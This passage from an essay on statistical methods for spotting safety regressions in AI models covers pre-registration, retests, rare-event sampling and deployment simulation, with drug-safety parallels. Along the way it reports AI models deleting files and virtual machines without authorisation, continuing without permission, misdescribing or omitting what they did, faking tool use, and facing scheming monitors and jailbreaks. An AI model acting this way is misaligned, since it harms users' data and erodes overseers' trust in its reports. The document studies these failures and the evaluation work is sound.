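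When the tasks are considered separately, however, the AI group had higher success rates in four of the five, including a core task that 68.8% completed with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates for that task were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). No other task showed a significant difference, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. The Bonferroni cutoff for four separate tasks would be 0.0125, so the evidence suggests but does not establish that AI helped.

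Comparing the total number of tasks completed can be more sensitive than comparing success in one task or the number of people who completed every task. Suppose AI raised the success rate in each of three tasks from 40% to 50%, with 77 people in each group. Either of the last two comparisons would detect the improvement less than a third of the time. Comparing totals would detect it nearly 60% of the time if success in one task were unrelated to success in the others, and less often if the same people tended to succeed at everything.

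Hong and colleagues did something similar after the trial, using a Bayesian model that allowed for differences between people and tasks. They estimated that AI made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

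The finding of "no significant difference in overall completion" is therefore true but not very informative. The interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and current models are much more capable.

### One category of output, or any severe output

Dilution also affects tests of AI models. Williams and colleagues found that extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 turns in an older OpenAI model to 4.6 in a newer one. In a million turns from each model, that would be 8 cases against 46, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But suppose the older model gave 1,000 policy-breaking replies of all kinds. If nothing else changed, the totals would be 1,000 and 1,038, with a p-value of about 0.4.

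The most common category will usually dominate a total across all kinds of harm. OpenAI's estimates for Sol, for instance, imply about 200 extra cases of disallowed sexual content per million turns, more than five times the increase in extremist content. The total doesn't account for severity, so it can't be used to judge which increase matters more. A count of severe outputs is more useful than a count of all violations, provided the evaluator applies the same standard of severity to every category.

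The two measures gave different results in OpenAI's April 2026 check of its coding agents. Both models had the same rate of severe misbehaviour, but some kinds of less serious misbehaviour had increased. Reporting only the severe rate would have left out those increases.

Counting all severe outputs together can still correct a misleading category score. A reply that threatens a religious group might belong under hate, harassment or violence, so a small change in the grader's instructions can move it between categories. Suppose severe hate rises from 20 cases to 40, while severe harassment falls from 60 to 40. The increase in hate would have a p-value of about 0.01, even though the total stayed at 80. This check works only if the evaluator counts each output once, even when it breaks several policies.

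The comparison with deaths is limited, though, because a death can be counted even if nobody knows the cause, while an output counts as severe only if a grader recognises it as harmful. OpenAI's monitor, for example, underrated most of the severe cases of kinds that its instructions didn't describe. A count of "any severe output" may therefore cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to describe. Asking graders whether a reply could cause serious harm in a way the policies don't mention would help to close this gap.

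A total from challenging prompts depends on how many prompts the evaluator wrote for each category. If a test has 500 prompts about hate and 50 about self-harm, a small improvement on hate can hide a serious decline on self-harm in the total.

### Naming both measures in advance

An evaluator who chooses a measure after seeing the results can usually find one that supports the conclusion they prefer. The best protection is to write down two measures beforehand, one counting the specific harm there is most reason to expect and the other counting all harms of the same severity. The evaluator should also state the largest acceptable increase in each, and calculate how much the total would rise if the specific harm doubled. If the total would barely rise, it cannot later be used as evidence that the specific harm is absent.

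Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, give similar advice for studies of whether AI helps people cause harm. They recommend registering the plan in advance and reporting p-values both with and without correction for multiple comparisons. They also say that a claim of safety needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an increase larger than a preset limit. The outcome depends on this limit. The main result of the biology trial would rule out a fivefold increase in success, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect worth worrying about, but not a doubling.

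When the specific harm rises and the total does not, the evaluator should first check whether the results really conflict. In the stroke example, the estimate for all deaths was 30 extra, give or take about 88. That is compatible with 30 extra stroke deaths, so the total gives no reason to dismiss them. The evaluator should then check neighbouring categories for signs that harms were relabelled.

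If the total rises but the specific harm does not, the cause is probably a harm the evaluator did not name, or a small increase in many harms at once. Breaking the total down by category may suggest where to look, but any category found this way needs testing on fresh data.

The hardest case is when the specific harm rises and the total clearly falls. Suppose there were 60 stroke deaths in the arm with the AI tool and 30 in the arm without it, but 900 deaths in all with the tool and 1,000 without. The tool would appear to save lives overall, and withdrawing it could cause more deaths than it prevented. That is a good reason to keep the tool in use while investigating the stroke deaths. The investigation is still needed, because the patients who die of strokes may not be the ones who benefit, and the developer may be able to fix the fault without losing the benefit.

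## Deciding whether to follow up

An evaluator who has checked a count and allowed for chance still has to decide whether to investigate the signal further. A strong excess and a plausible mechanism make the harm more likely to be real. A real increase would matter more if the harm were severe, could reach many people, or could not be undone. The evaluator weighs all of this against the time and money that more testing would take.

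Statistical significance covers only a small part of what matters in deciding whether to follow up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares a fast ChatGPT model with its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, and marks two falls on challenging prompts as significant. The score for gore fell from 0.867 to 0.703, and the score for sexual content fell from 0.857 to 0.806. The score for hate fell more than the score for sexual content, from 0.904 to 0.827, but that fall was not significant, perhaps because the test had fewer prompts. The score for sexual content involving minors, arguably the most serious category in the table, fell from 0.845 to 0.810. That fall was not significant either, and OpenAI described the two models as comparable in that category.

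The earlier scores in the same table make this less reassuring. Four successive Instant models scored 0.924, 0.908, 0.845 and 0.810 for content involving minors, so the failure rate rose from 7.6% to 19% in three releases. A harm this severe deserved a follow-up whether or not the last drop was statistically significant. OpenAI may have done one, because in its August figures the score rises from 0.829 for the original GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.991 for the May update. It did not explain the improvement.

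### Why a p-value cannot decide alone

The chance that a flagged increase is real depends on how common real increases are. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 comparisons using a test that detects 60% of real increases (its power) and flags 2% of the comparisons in which nothing has changed.

| Comparisons with a real increase | Real increases flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flag is real |
|---|---|---|---|
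| 5% | 30 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 61% |
| 1% | 6 of 10 | about 20 of 990 | 23% |

Both rows use the same test and cutoff and differ only in the prior probability, which is the chance of a real increase before anyone sees the result. A flag multiplies the odds of a real increase by the power divided by the false-alarm rate, here 60/2, or 30. Odds of 5 to 95 become about 1.6 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become about 0.3 to 1. If the test had only 20% power, a flag would multiply the odds by 10, and even with a 5% prior it would reflect a real increase only about a third of the time.

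This calculation treats every flag alike, although a p-value of 0.0001 is much stronger evidence than one just under the cutoff. It also requires a prior, which a developer can roughly estimate from the share of its past comparisons in a category that turned out to involve a real increase.

A plausible mechanism is a reason to use a higher prior that a harm signal is real. When OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took more severe unauthorised actions in coding tasks than GPT-5.5, it suspected that Sol's greater persistence was partly responsible. The effects had been stronger when instructions told the model to keep going. If developers have just trained a model to be more persistent, an increase in unauthorised actions is much easier to believe than an increase in hate. Developers should write down the side effects they expect before the test, because it is easy to think of a mechanism for almost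 any result afterwards.

### Following up a signal that is probably false

A follow-up can be worthwhile even if the signal is probably false, because a retest is often cheap compared with the harm it could prevent. Take the signal with a 23% chance of being real. Suppose a real increase would double harmful replies from 2 to 4 per 100,000 turns, in a service that handles a million turns a day. That would add 20 harmful replies a day, or 1,200 over the 60 days before another model replaces this one. If each does $500 of harm, the total is $600,000.

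Suppose also that a safeguard could prevent all of this harm but would cost $100,000, mostly from blocking some legitimate requests. A retest before release would cost $20,000, detect a real increase 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 2% of the time.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ignore the signal | $138,000 |
| Add the safeguard at once | $100,000 |
| Retest, and add the safeguard only if the increase recurs | about $68,000 |

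Ignoring the signal has an expected cost of $138,000 (23% of $600,000). Retesting has an expected cost of about $67,500, which includes $20,000 for the test, $18,400 for safeguards against real increases, $27,600 for real harm that the retest misses, and about $1,500 for unnecessary safeguards. Retesting is therefore the best choice, even though there is a 77% chance that the signal is false.

The best choice depends on the probability that the increase is real. Ignoring the signal is best if that probability is below about 5.5%. Above about 39%, it is better to add the safeguard without waiting for a retest. The signal in the first row of the earlier table has a 61% chance of being real, so it would justify adding the safeguard immediately.

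The decision to retest doesn't depend on an exact price for a harmful reply. The $500 figure is only an assumption, and many people will object to setting a price. At a 23% probability, retesting is the cheapest choice if each harmful reply costs between about $180 and $1,090, so people who disagree about whether the cost is $200 or $1,000 can still agree to retest. Above that range, it is cheaper to add the safeguard at once.

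Exposure also matters a great deal. If the service handled 100 million turns a day, and the safeguard also cost 100 times as much, a retest would be worthwhile for any signal with more than about a 0.5% chance of being real. For the most widely used models, the cost of a retest is rarely a good reason to skip it.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The possibility of permanent harm, such as the loss of a file a user may never recover, is a reason to act on weaker evidence. A developer can remove a safeguard a week later if it proves unnecessary.

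OpenAI faced this problem with Sol's unauthorised actions. The increase had appeared both in simulated coding tasks and in the company's internal use of the model. In one internal case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it substituted three others without asking, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on one might be lost. OpenAI judged the absolute rate to be low. It released the model in July 2026 and advised users to supervise its coding work, particularly during long tasks.

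Soon afterwards the investor Matt Shumer reported that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and the engineer Bruno Lemos reported losing a production database. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, a Romanian news report, OpenAI found that such incidents happened mainly when users gave its coding agent full access to their computers without a sandbox (an isolated environment). The model tried to create a temporary folder by redirecting a setting that identifies the user's home folder, and sometimes deleted the home folder by mistake.

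A few incidents don't show that the release was wrong, since they don't establish how often the harm occurs and the model was useful to many other people. But the signal had already appeared in two settings, and the harm was hard to reverse. A confirmation step before large deletions would probably have been little burden, and would have protected users better than advising them to supervise the model.

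### What carries over from drug safety

Drug regulators have long experience with signals that are probably false but could be serious. The European Medicines Agency's guidance on signal management divides the work into stages. In the detection stage, staff or software flag an event that seems unusually common among people taking a drug. In the validation stage, a reviewer quickly checks whether the evidence justifies a proper analysis. The reviewer asks, for example, whether the event followed the dose, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether the drug's leaflet already mentions it.

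Signals are prioritised by how severe and reversible the harm is, how many patients it could affect and how strong the evidence looks. In the assessment stage, reviewers weigh all the available evidence, including trials and scientific literature. The agency's safety committee can then recommend anything from routine monitoring to a new warning, a further study or suspension of the drug. Urgent signals are handled sooner, and companies must notify regulators of the most serious safety issues within three working days.

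AI developers could adopt much of this directly. Separating validation from assessment lets a reviewer say that a signal is worth examining without claiming that it is real. A written list of open signals, each with a priority and a named person responsible, makes it less likely that one is forgotten while everyone is busy with the next release. The approach also suits the lenient screening that many AI evaluations need, because most flags will fail validation and take little work.

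The drug-safety timetable applies less well to AI models. A drug stays chemically the same for decades, but OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both May and June 2026 and replaced it in August. A three-month review would describe a model that most people had stopped using. Developers can move faster, though, because they can rerun the old and new models on demand, whereas drug regulators often have to wait for more patients to fall ill.

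Authority is also divided very differently. A drug company cannot close a serious signal if the regulator disagrees. An AI developer usually detects the signal, assesses it and decides what to do, and often chooses how much of this to publish.

Large clinical trials also limit the sponsor's control by using an independent data monitoring committee, a small group of clinicians and statisticians who do not work for the sponsor. The committee sees the results for each arm while the researchers remain blinded. Following rules it agreed before the trial started, it recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The safety board in the 2021 kidney-alert trial had this role.

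The same arrangement would work almost unchanged for a trial of an AI tool in clinics. For model tests before release, blinding the researchers matters less, but independence from the launch schedule would be just as valuable. Two or three outsiders could receive every flagged regression and the underlying cases, and publish their recommendation whether or not the developer followed it. The practical obstacles are that flagged conversations may contain private information and that the committee needs to be available within days. The committee can also miss a harm if it receives only pooled results, as happened in the kidney trial.

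### From watching to withdrawal

The easiest response is to record the signal and watch for it to recur. OpenAI did this for emotional reliance, a test of whether a model encourages unhealthy dependence on it. GPT-5.5 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor, but the fall was not significant and online experiments showed no increase in bad responses. In OpenAI's later figures, the score fell from 0.987 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.965 for GPT-5.5 Instant, then rose to 0.988 after the May update. It fell again from 0.989 for the June update to 0.961 for the August version of Sol, a result OpenAI described as comparable too. Anyone checking a good log would see that this was the second such fall in four months, which is more worrying than either fall alone.

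Reading more cases takes a few hours or days. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes two tests in which a monitor got worse at detecting problems from the model's written reasoning. Staff reviewed the errors by hand and found that in the scheming test, the monitor often flagged behaviour that looked generally suspicious but was not the specific failure the grader counted. In the memory test, the model seemed to use a planted hint in its reasoning, but the grader detected no effect on the final answer. OpenAI concluded that faults in the tests probably explained much of the decline, and planned to leave both tests out of future cards until it had fixed them.

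This explanation is plausible, but dropping the tests was risky. If part of the decline was real, later models could get worse without anyone outside the company seeing it. OpenAI could have kept publishing the flawed scores with a warning until the replacements were ready.

A retest on fresh data is usually the next step. It takes more work than reading cases, but it is the only option so far that can show whether the excess was due to chance.

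A developer can also add a safeguard before knowing whether the increase is real or what caused it. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI added a system-level measure to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. The score for gore had fallen three times as far, but the only protections OpenAI mentioned for it were for users it believed to be under 18. OpenAI may have reasonably judged that sexual content was the more serious problem. It runs these tests on the model without its safeguards, so the published scores don't show how well the new measure worked.

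OpenAI made a similar choice in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that both models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, which it found substantially reduced the omissions. This was quick and took little effort, but people who use the models outside Codex will not benefit unless they add similar instructions. OpenAI also adjusted the models' refusal boundaries after finding that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's refusals).

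Neither change explains why the models got worse. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, wanted more curiosity about the scores that had regressed. That criticism seems fair, because a safeguard that hides a symptom also makes finding the cause less urgent.

Safeguards can cost as much as retests or more. For example, OpenAI added misalignment monitoring to all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involved tools, and said the extra computing cost was significant.

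Delaying or cancelling a release costs far more. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. One improvement was that it gave up less easily on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the company planned to investigate the cause while continuing to refine the model.

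A developer can also release a model to fewer people, or with some abilities switched off. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the April 2025 ChatGPT update. Withdrawal is more disruptive than a delay because people already depend on the system, so retesting is usually most useful before release.

### Triggers fixed in advance

Developers can decide case by case or commit to a response before they see the results. OpenAI's statement in the GPT-5.4 card falls between the two. OpenAI wrote that if it saw "more substantial deterioration in the most safety-relevant categories", it would investigate further and assess the model more cautiously. But it did not say how much deterioration would count as substantial or which categories were the most safety-relevant, so almost any decision would be consistent with the statement.

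By July, OpenAI was using a fixed cutoff to flag changes, set at 0.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still had no published rule for responding to them. When the cutoff flagged an increase in Sol's disallowed sexual content, OpenAI judged that the model met its "safety bar" and that the increase did not materially change the overall risk. At a rate of 0.07%, that judgment may well be right, but readers cannot check it because OpenAI did not say what rate would have failed.

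The main reason to fix triggers in advance is that the developer has an interest in releasing the model. In the cost comparison above, suppose the developer counted only a tenth of the harm to users, or $60,000. The safeguard costs $100,000, so the developer would not add it even if the increase were certain to be real. Staff who have worked on a model for months will also tend to find the innocent explanation more convincing, and a rule written before the results are in limits how much this tendency can affect the decision.

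One problem with fixed triggers is ambiguous wording. Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required additional safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. It based that belief on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, and conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". A developer that interprets its own trigger after testing a model regains much of the discretion that the trigger was supposed to remove.

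A fixed rule can also miss a harm that nobody foresaw, or force an expensive response to an obvious grading error. A developer that knows a small excess will delay a launch has a reason to run smaller tests, which are less likely to detect such an excess.

Case-by-case judgement can be strict. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, despite what must have been considerable commercial pressure to announce it. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name. Two months later, OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models, which also did worse than an earlier model in two alignment tests. Both decisions may have been correct, since the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and the added instructions reduced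 the omissions. But without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same one both times.

Some developers set the trigger below the level that would worry them, so that it prompts preparation instead of an immediate halt. Google does this with "early warning" thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one for cyberattacks in 2025, Google planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both cases concerned what a model could do, but the same approach would suit a small excess in a count of harmful replies.

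For rare harms, the most defensible rule is a fixed minimum response that staff can exceed but not skip. A developer could commit to reading every case behind any increase that passes its screening cutoff, and to retesting before release if the harm is severe or permanent, even when the increase is not statistically significant. It could also apply the rule to comparisons with a fixed older model, which would have caught the gradual decline on content involving minors. Staff could still decide that an obvious labelling error needs no retest, but they would have to publish the reason and get approval from somebody not responsible for the launch.

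## Repeating the test on fresh data

An evaluator who follows up the 10-versus-2 result needs new data, because a signal found in the original 200,000 turns cannot be confirmed with those same turns. The harm attracted attention because its count was high, and the count was probably high partly by chance. Chance is unlikely to raise the count as much in a second test, so the excess will usually be smaller, even if the harm is real.

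This shrinkage can be large when the first test was small. Suppose the new model doubles the true rate of harm, from 2 to 4 per 100,000 turns. A test with 100,000 turns per model will show an excess of two events on average. But with a two-sided cutoff of 0.05, the exact test cannot flag an excess smaller than six (six events against none). It will flag the doubling less than 5% of the time, and when it does, the excess will average about seven events, compared with two in a repeat of the same size. An evaluator who expected another seven might decide that the problem had gone away, although the model is just as harmful.

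If the rate never changed, the excess in the repeat will average zero. An unchanged rate probably explains why the apparent tenfold rise in meningitis with the RTS,S malaria vaccine did not recur in the pilot programme.

The new data are best analyzed separately, even though a larger sample usually gives a better answer, because the old data were already used to judge the harm likely enough to be worth retesting. Suppose the repeat finds three harmful turns from each model. Adding the original 10 and 2 gives 13 against 5, with a one-sided p-value of 0.048. The combined result would pass a cutoff of 0.05, although the new data show no difference between the models.

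### Planning the repeat

The evaluator first writes down one hypothesis, such as "the new model gives more harmful replies of this kind than the old one in ordinary conversations". Because the hypothesis is directional, a one-sided test is reasonable. If the evaluator also tests long conversations or a particular language, the correction for multiple comparisons has to include each extra hypothesis.

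The plan then fixes the definition of the harm, the grader and its instructions, how reviewers will settle borderline cases, and the number of turns. It should also say what the evaluator will do if some data are unusable. Dating the plan and giving a copy to somebody outside the team makes later changes visible.

Rerunning the original prompts gives only partly fresh data. It accounts for chance variation in the models' replies, but not in the choice of prompts. If three unusual prompts produced most of the original excess, they will probably do so again. The evaluator should therefore draw new prompts from the same source and keep the old ones for investigating the cause.

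Both models should answer the new prompts during the same period. Williams and colleagues found that ChatGPT's rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than they changed when the next model replaced it. Changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) may explain some of that variation. Whatever the cause, a new model tested in June could look worse than an old one tested in May for reasons unrelated to the model.

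Reviewers then label the results without knowing which model produced them. The evaluator analyses only the new data, and does so once, when the sample reaches its planned size. Analysing the data earlier requires a statistical test designed for repeated analyses.

### How many turns it takes

The size of the repeat should depend on the smallest increase worth detecting rather than on the increase seen in the first test, which is probably exaggerated. If the new model's rate of harm is double the old model's and both produce the same number of turns, two-thirds of the harmful turns should come from the new model, compared with half if the rates are equal. With 54 harmful turns, that means 36 from the new model instead of 27. Chance typically moves the count by a little under four in either direction. A cutoff of about 33 gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the rates are equal and detects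 a doubling 80% of the time.

If the two models' rates are 2 and 4 harmful turns per 100,000, running 100,000 turns on each model will produce about six harmful turns in total. The evaluator therefore needs about 900,000 turns per model to collect 54 harmful turns. Detecting a larger increase takes far fewer turns.

| Increase to detect | New model's share of harmful turns | Harmful turns needed | Turns per model |
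|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 153 | 3.1 million |
| Doubling | 67% | 54 | 900,000 |
| Tripling | 75% | 23 | 290,000 |
| Fivefold | 83% | 12 | 100,000 |

These figures use a bell-curve approximation. The exact test needs about a tenth more turns to detect the doubling and a quarter more to detect the fivefold increase. The figures also assume that turns are independent, so the evaluator should either draw one turn from each conversation or enlarge the sample to allow for clustering.

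An evaluator who assumed the original fivefold increase was accurate would plan a repeat with about 100,000 turns per model. If the true increase were a doubling, that repeat would miss it about nine times in ten. A repeat with 900,000 turns would usually detect the doubling, and the results that passed the cutoff would overstate the true excess by only about a seventh.

A larger repeat is also much more informative when it finds no difference. If the 54 harmful turns split evenly, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.6 to 1.8. That would rule out a doubling but not a 50% increase.

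### A cancer scare in a heart trial

A well-documented example of this kind of follow-up involves the cholesterol drug ezetimibe. In the SEAS trial, 1,873 patients with a narrowed heart valve received either a placebo or ezetimibe combined with simvastatin, an older cholesterol drug. After about four years, 101 patients on the drugs had developed cancer, compared with 65 on placebo. Chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time. But the finding was unexpected, and cancer was one of many side effects that could have shown an excess.

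*Analyses of cancer data from three ezetimibe trials* (2008) treated the SEAS result as a hypothesis and tested it on data from two larger trials that were still running. SHARP had 9,264 patients, followed for an average of 2.7 years, and IMPROVE-IT had 11,353, followed for an average of one year. The researchers left the SEAS patients out of the test.

If ezetimibe had raised cancer rates as much as SEAS suggested, the 639 cancers in the other two trials would have split into roughly 389 among patients taking the drug and 250 among those not taking it. The actual split was 313 to 326. The relative risk was 0.96, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.12, well below the ratio of about 1.55 in SEAS. Other researchers had already collected these data, but they still counted as fresh because the original signal was not based on them.

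The main weakness was the short follow-up, since many cancers take years to develop. The researchers found no sign that the risk grew with longer follow-up, but one year is too short for that finding to be very reassuring.

The test also raised a new signal. In SHARP and IMPROVE-IT combined, 97 patients taking ezetimibe died of cancer, compared with 72 not taking it (p = 0.07). CancerNetwork reported that Thomas Fleming pointed out this 34% increase in an editorial published with the SEAS results, while noting that interim data were a problematic basis for conclusions. Patients taking ezetimibe had fewer non-fatal cancers (216 against 254). Splitting a total into two parts often makes one part look worse, so the excess in cancer deaths needed its own test.

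Later data made it possible to answer both questions. When SHARP finished, 438 patients on the drugs had developed cancer, compared with 439 on placebo. IMPROVE-IT eventually followed 17,708 patients for a median of six years. *Prospective Evaluation of Malignancy in 17,708 Patients Randomized to Ezetimibe Versus Placebo* (Giugliano, Gencer and colleagues, 2020) reported that after seven years, 10.2% of patients given ezetimibe had developed cancer, compared with 10.3% given placebo. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates over time, was 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. For deaths from cancer it was 1.04, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.23. That interval makes a 34% increase unlikely, although some of these deaths had also been in the 2008 analysis, so the second test did not use completely fresh data.

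Another follow-up shows how much small counts can vary. HealthDay reported on a study that followed the SEAS patients for 21 months after the trial ended. Among those with no history of cancer, there were 12 new cases in the group that had taken the drugs and 22 in the placebo group. The interval for the hazard ratio was 0.27 to 1.11, which includes 1, meaning no difference between the groups. Concluding from this that ezetimibe prevents cancer would be as wrong as concluding from SEAS that it causes cancer.

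The full cancer analysis of IMPROVE-IT came 12 years after the SEAS result, whereas a developer can often retest a model in days. A trial of an AI tool in clinics is closer to the ezetimibe case, because a second trial may take years to recruit patients. If another trial of a similar tool is already under way, its data monitoring committee could check for the signal in that trial's interim data without revealing the results to the researchers.

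### Sampling where the harm is commoner

Testing 900,000 turns per model may be too expensive, and rarer harms need many more. Importance sampling reduces the number by concentrating the test where harm is more common, then correcting the result. The evaluator weights each harmful case by how likely it was to arise in ordinary use, divided by how likely it was to arise in the test:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

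Here k is the number of cases in the test, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if case i is harmful and 0 if it is not. Case i has probability p(xᵢ) in ordinary use and q(xᵢ) in the test.

Suppose a filter can identify the 5% of conversations that produce 90% of the harmful turns. The old model's rate within that 5% is 36 harmful turns per 100,000, compared with 2 per 100,000 overall. The evaluator draws half the test from these risky conversations and half from the rest. This makes risky conversations ten times as common as in ordinary use, so each harmful turn in them counts as 0.1 (5% divided by 50%). Each harmful turn in the rest counts as 1.9 (95% divided by 50%).

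If the new model has doubled the rate, 50,000 risky turns per model will produce about 54 harmful ones, as many as 900,000 ordinary turns would. The other half of the test brings the total to 100,000 turns per model. It is too small to detect much, but the evaluator should still include it, because no weighting could recover the harm in the other 95% of conversations if the test left them out entirely. A filter that learned from the old model's failures may also miss a new kind of failure.

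Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's replies to a single request, which lets them estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and their altered version gives one in five. In 500 samples, the altered version produces about 100 harmful answers. If each is 2,000 times less likely under the original, each has a weight of 1/2,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, they would include no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

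The weights vary between answers, and a few very large ones can dominate the estimate. The altered version may also rarely produce the harmful answers that the original tends to give. Angell and colleagues reduce these problems by choosing an altered version that stays reasonably close to the original. Overall, their method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

They also used it to measure how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. The rewordings kept the meaning and used no tricks to get round refusals, but they could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A very precise retest of a few fixed requests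 may therefore be a poor guide to what users will encounter, which is another reason to draw new prompts.

The method requires access to the model's internals, so a developer can use it but an outside evaluator usually cannot. The grader's mistakes also affect the estimate, and a mistake on a heavily weighted answer can change it a lot. Angell and colleagues tested the method on fairly small models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, and only in single exchanges. They explain how to extend the method to reasoning models and longer conversations, but did not test the extensions.

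Another method, from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), requires only sending prompts and reading the replies. It works towards a rare event in steps, starting with 1,000 random prompts and keeping the 10% with the most extreme replies. It then generates variations on those prompts, keeps only those whose replies are at least as extreme, and repeats the process. After three such steps, the prompts in the sample represent the most extreme 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, of all the prompts the method could have generated. If a third of them produce the event, its probability is about one in 3,000.

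They applied this to replies of at least 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which waste computing power. At one setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had about a one in 3,000 chance of producing such a reply, an estimate that took 3,700 prompts. GPT-5.4 produced one about 1.3% of the time.

These estimates are not rates in ordinary use, because the method builds its prompts from token sequences that few users would type. Changing the small model that helps build the prompts also changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues recommend using the estimates to compare models on the same set of prompts. They checked the method against direct sampling in only four cases, and do not claim accuracy for much rarer events. They also studied only excessive length and repetition, which a computer can measure exactly. Applying the method to harmful content would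 require a grader that could rank mildly bad replies as well as identify the worst ones.

Rare-event methods can also give falsely reassuring estimates. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared several methods on very small models. Previous researchers had measured the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, using about four billion random inputs. For the rarest events, two importance-sampling methods often found no examples and estimated a probability of exactly zero. A third method tended to overestimate, and Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased but sometimes gave estimates that were much too low.

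The best method depends on how serious each kind of error is. Overestimates lead to unnecessary work, but an estimate of zero could lead an evaluator to dismiss a real harm. Before relying on a zero, the evaluator should check that the same method can find a known harm about as rare as the suspected one.

### Replaying conversations before release

Before releasing a model, a developer has no real conversations with it to test. OpenAI based its estimates for Sol on deployment simulation, in which the developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with an older model and has the new model write the next reply. The share of these replies that a grader labels harmful is a forecast of the rate of harmful replies after release.

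Williams and colleagues tested such forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, 11 of disallowed content and nine of other behaviour, such as lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4 they registered their forecasts and statistical tests before release. They then improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts in April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results.

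When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was a test, it classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations. For conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9% in each group. Replays are therefore realistic enough to be useful for retesting a signal from an artificial test, where the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the test.

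The forecasts were often close. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15. The largest errors were around ten times as big.

The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. In the nine content categories that also had challenging prompts, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven for the challenging prompts. Across all the tracked categories, it was right about 84% of changes that large.

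These percentages are less useful before release, because nobody knows in advance which categories will change a lot. Across changes of every size in the nine categories, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases (74%), compared with 16 for the challenging prompts. Some of its correct results were also based on very few events. For example, the simulation correctly showed extremist content rising with GPT-5.4, but only from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 turns, which was probably an increase from one case to two in about 200,000 replayed conversations.

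The simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were closer than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, and the registered test showed no advantage (p = 0.66). The comparison with challenging prompts was more favourable but depended on the version of the analysis. The p-value was 0.13 for the original forecasts, 0.006 for the revised ones, and 0.047 once the researchers had corrected errors they found after seeing the results. They published all three and do not treat the last as confirmation.

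The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a steep fall, but the rate tripled.

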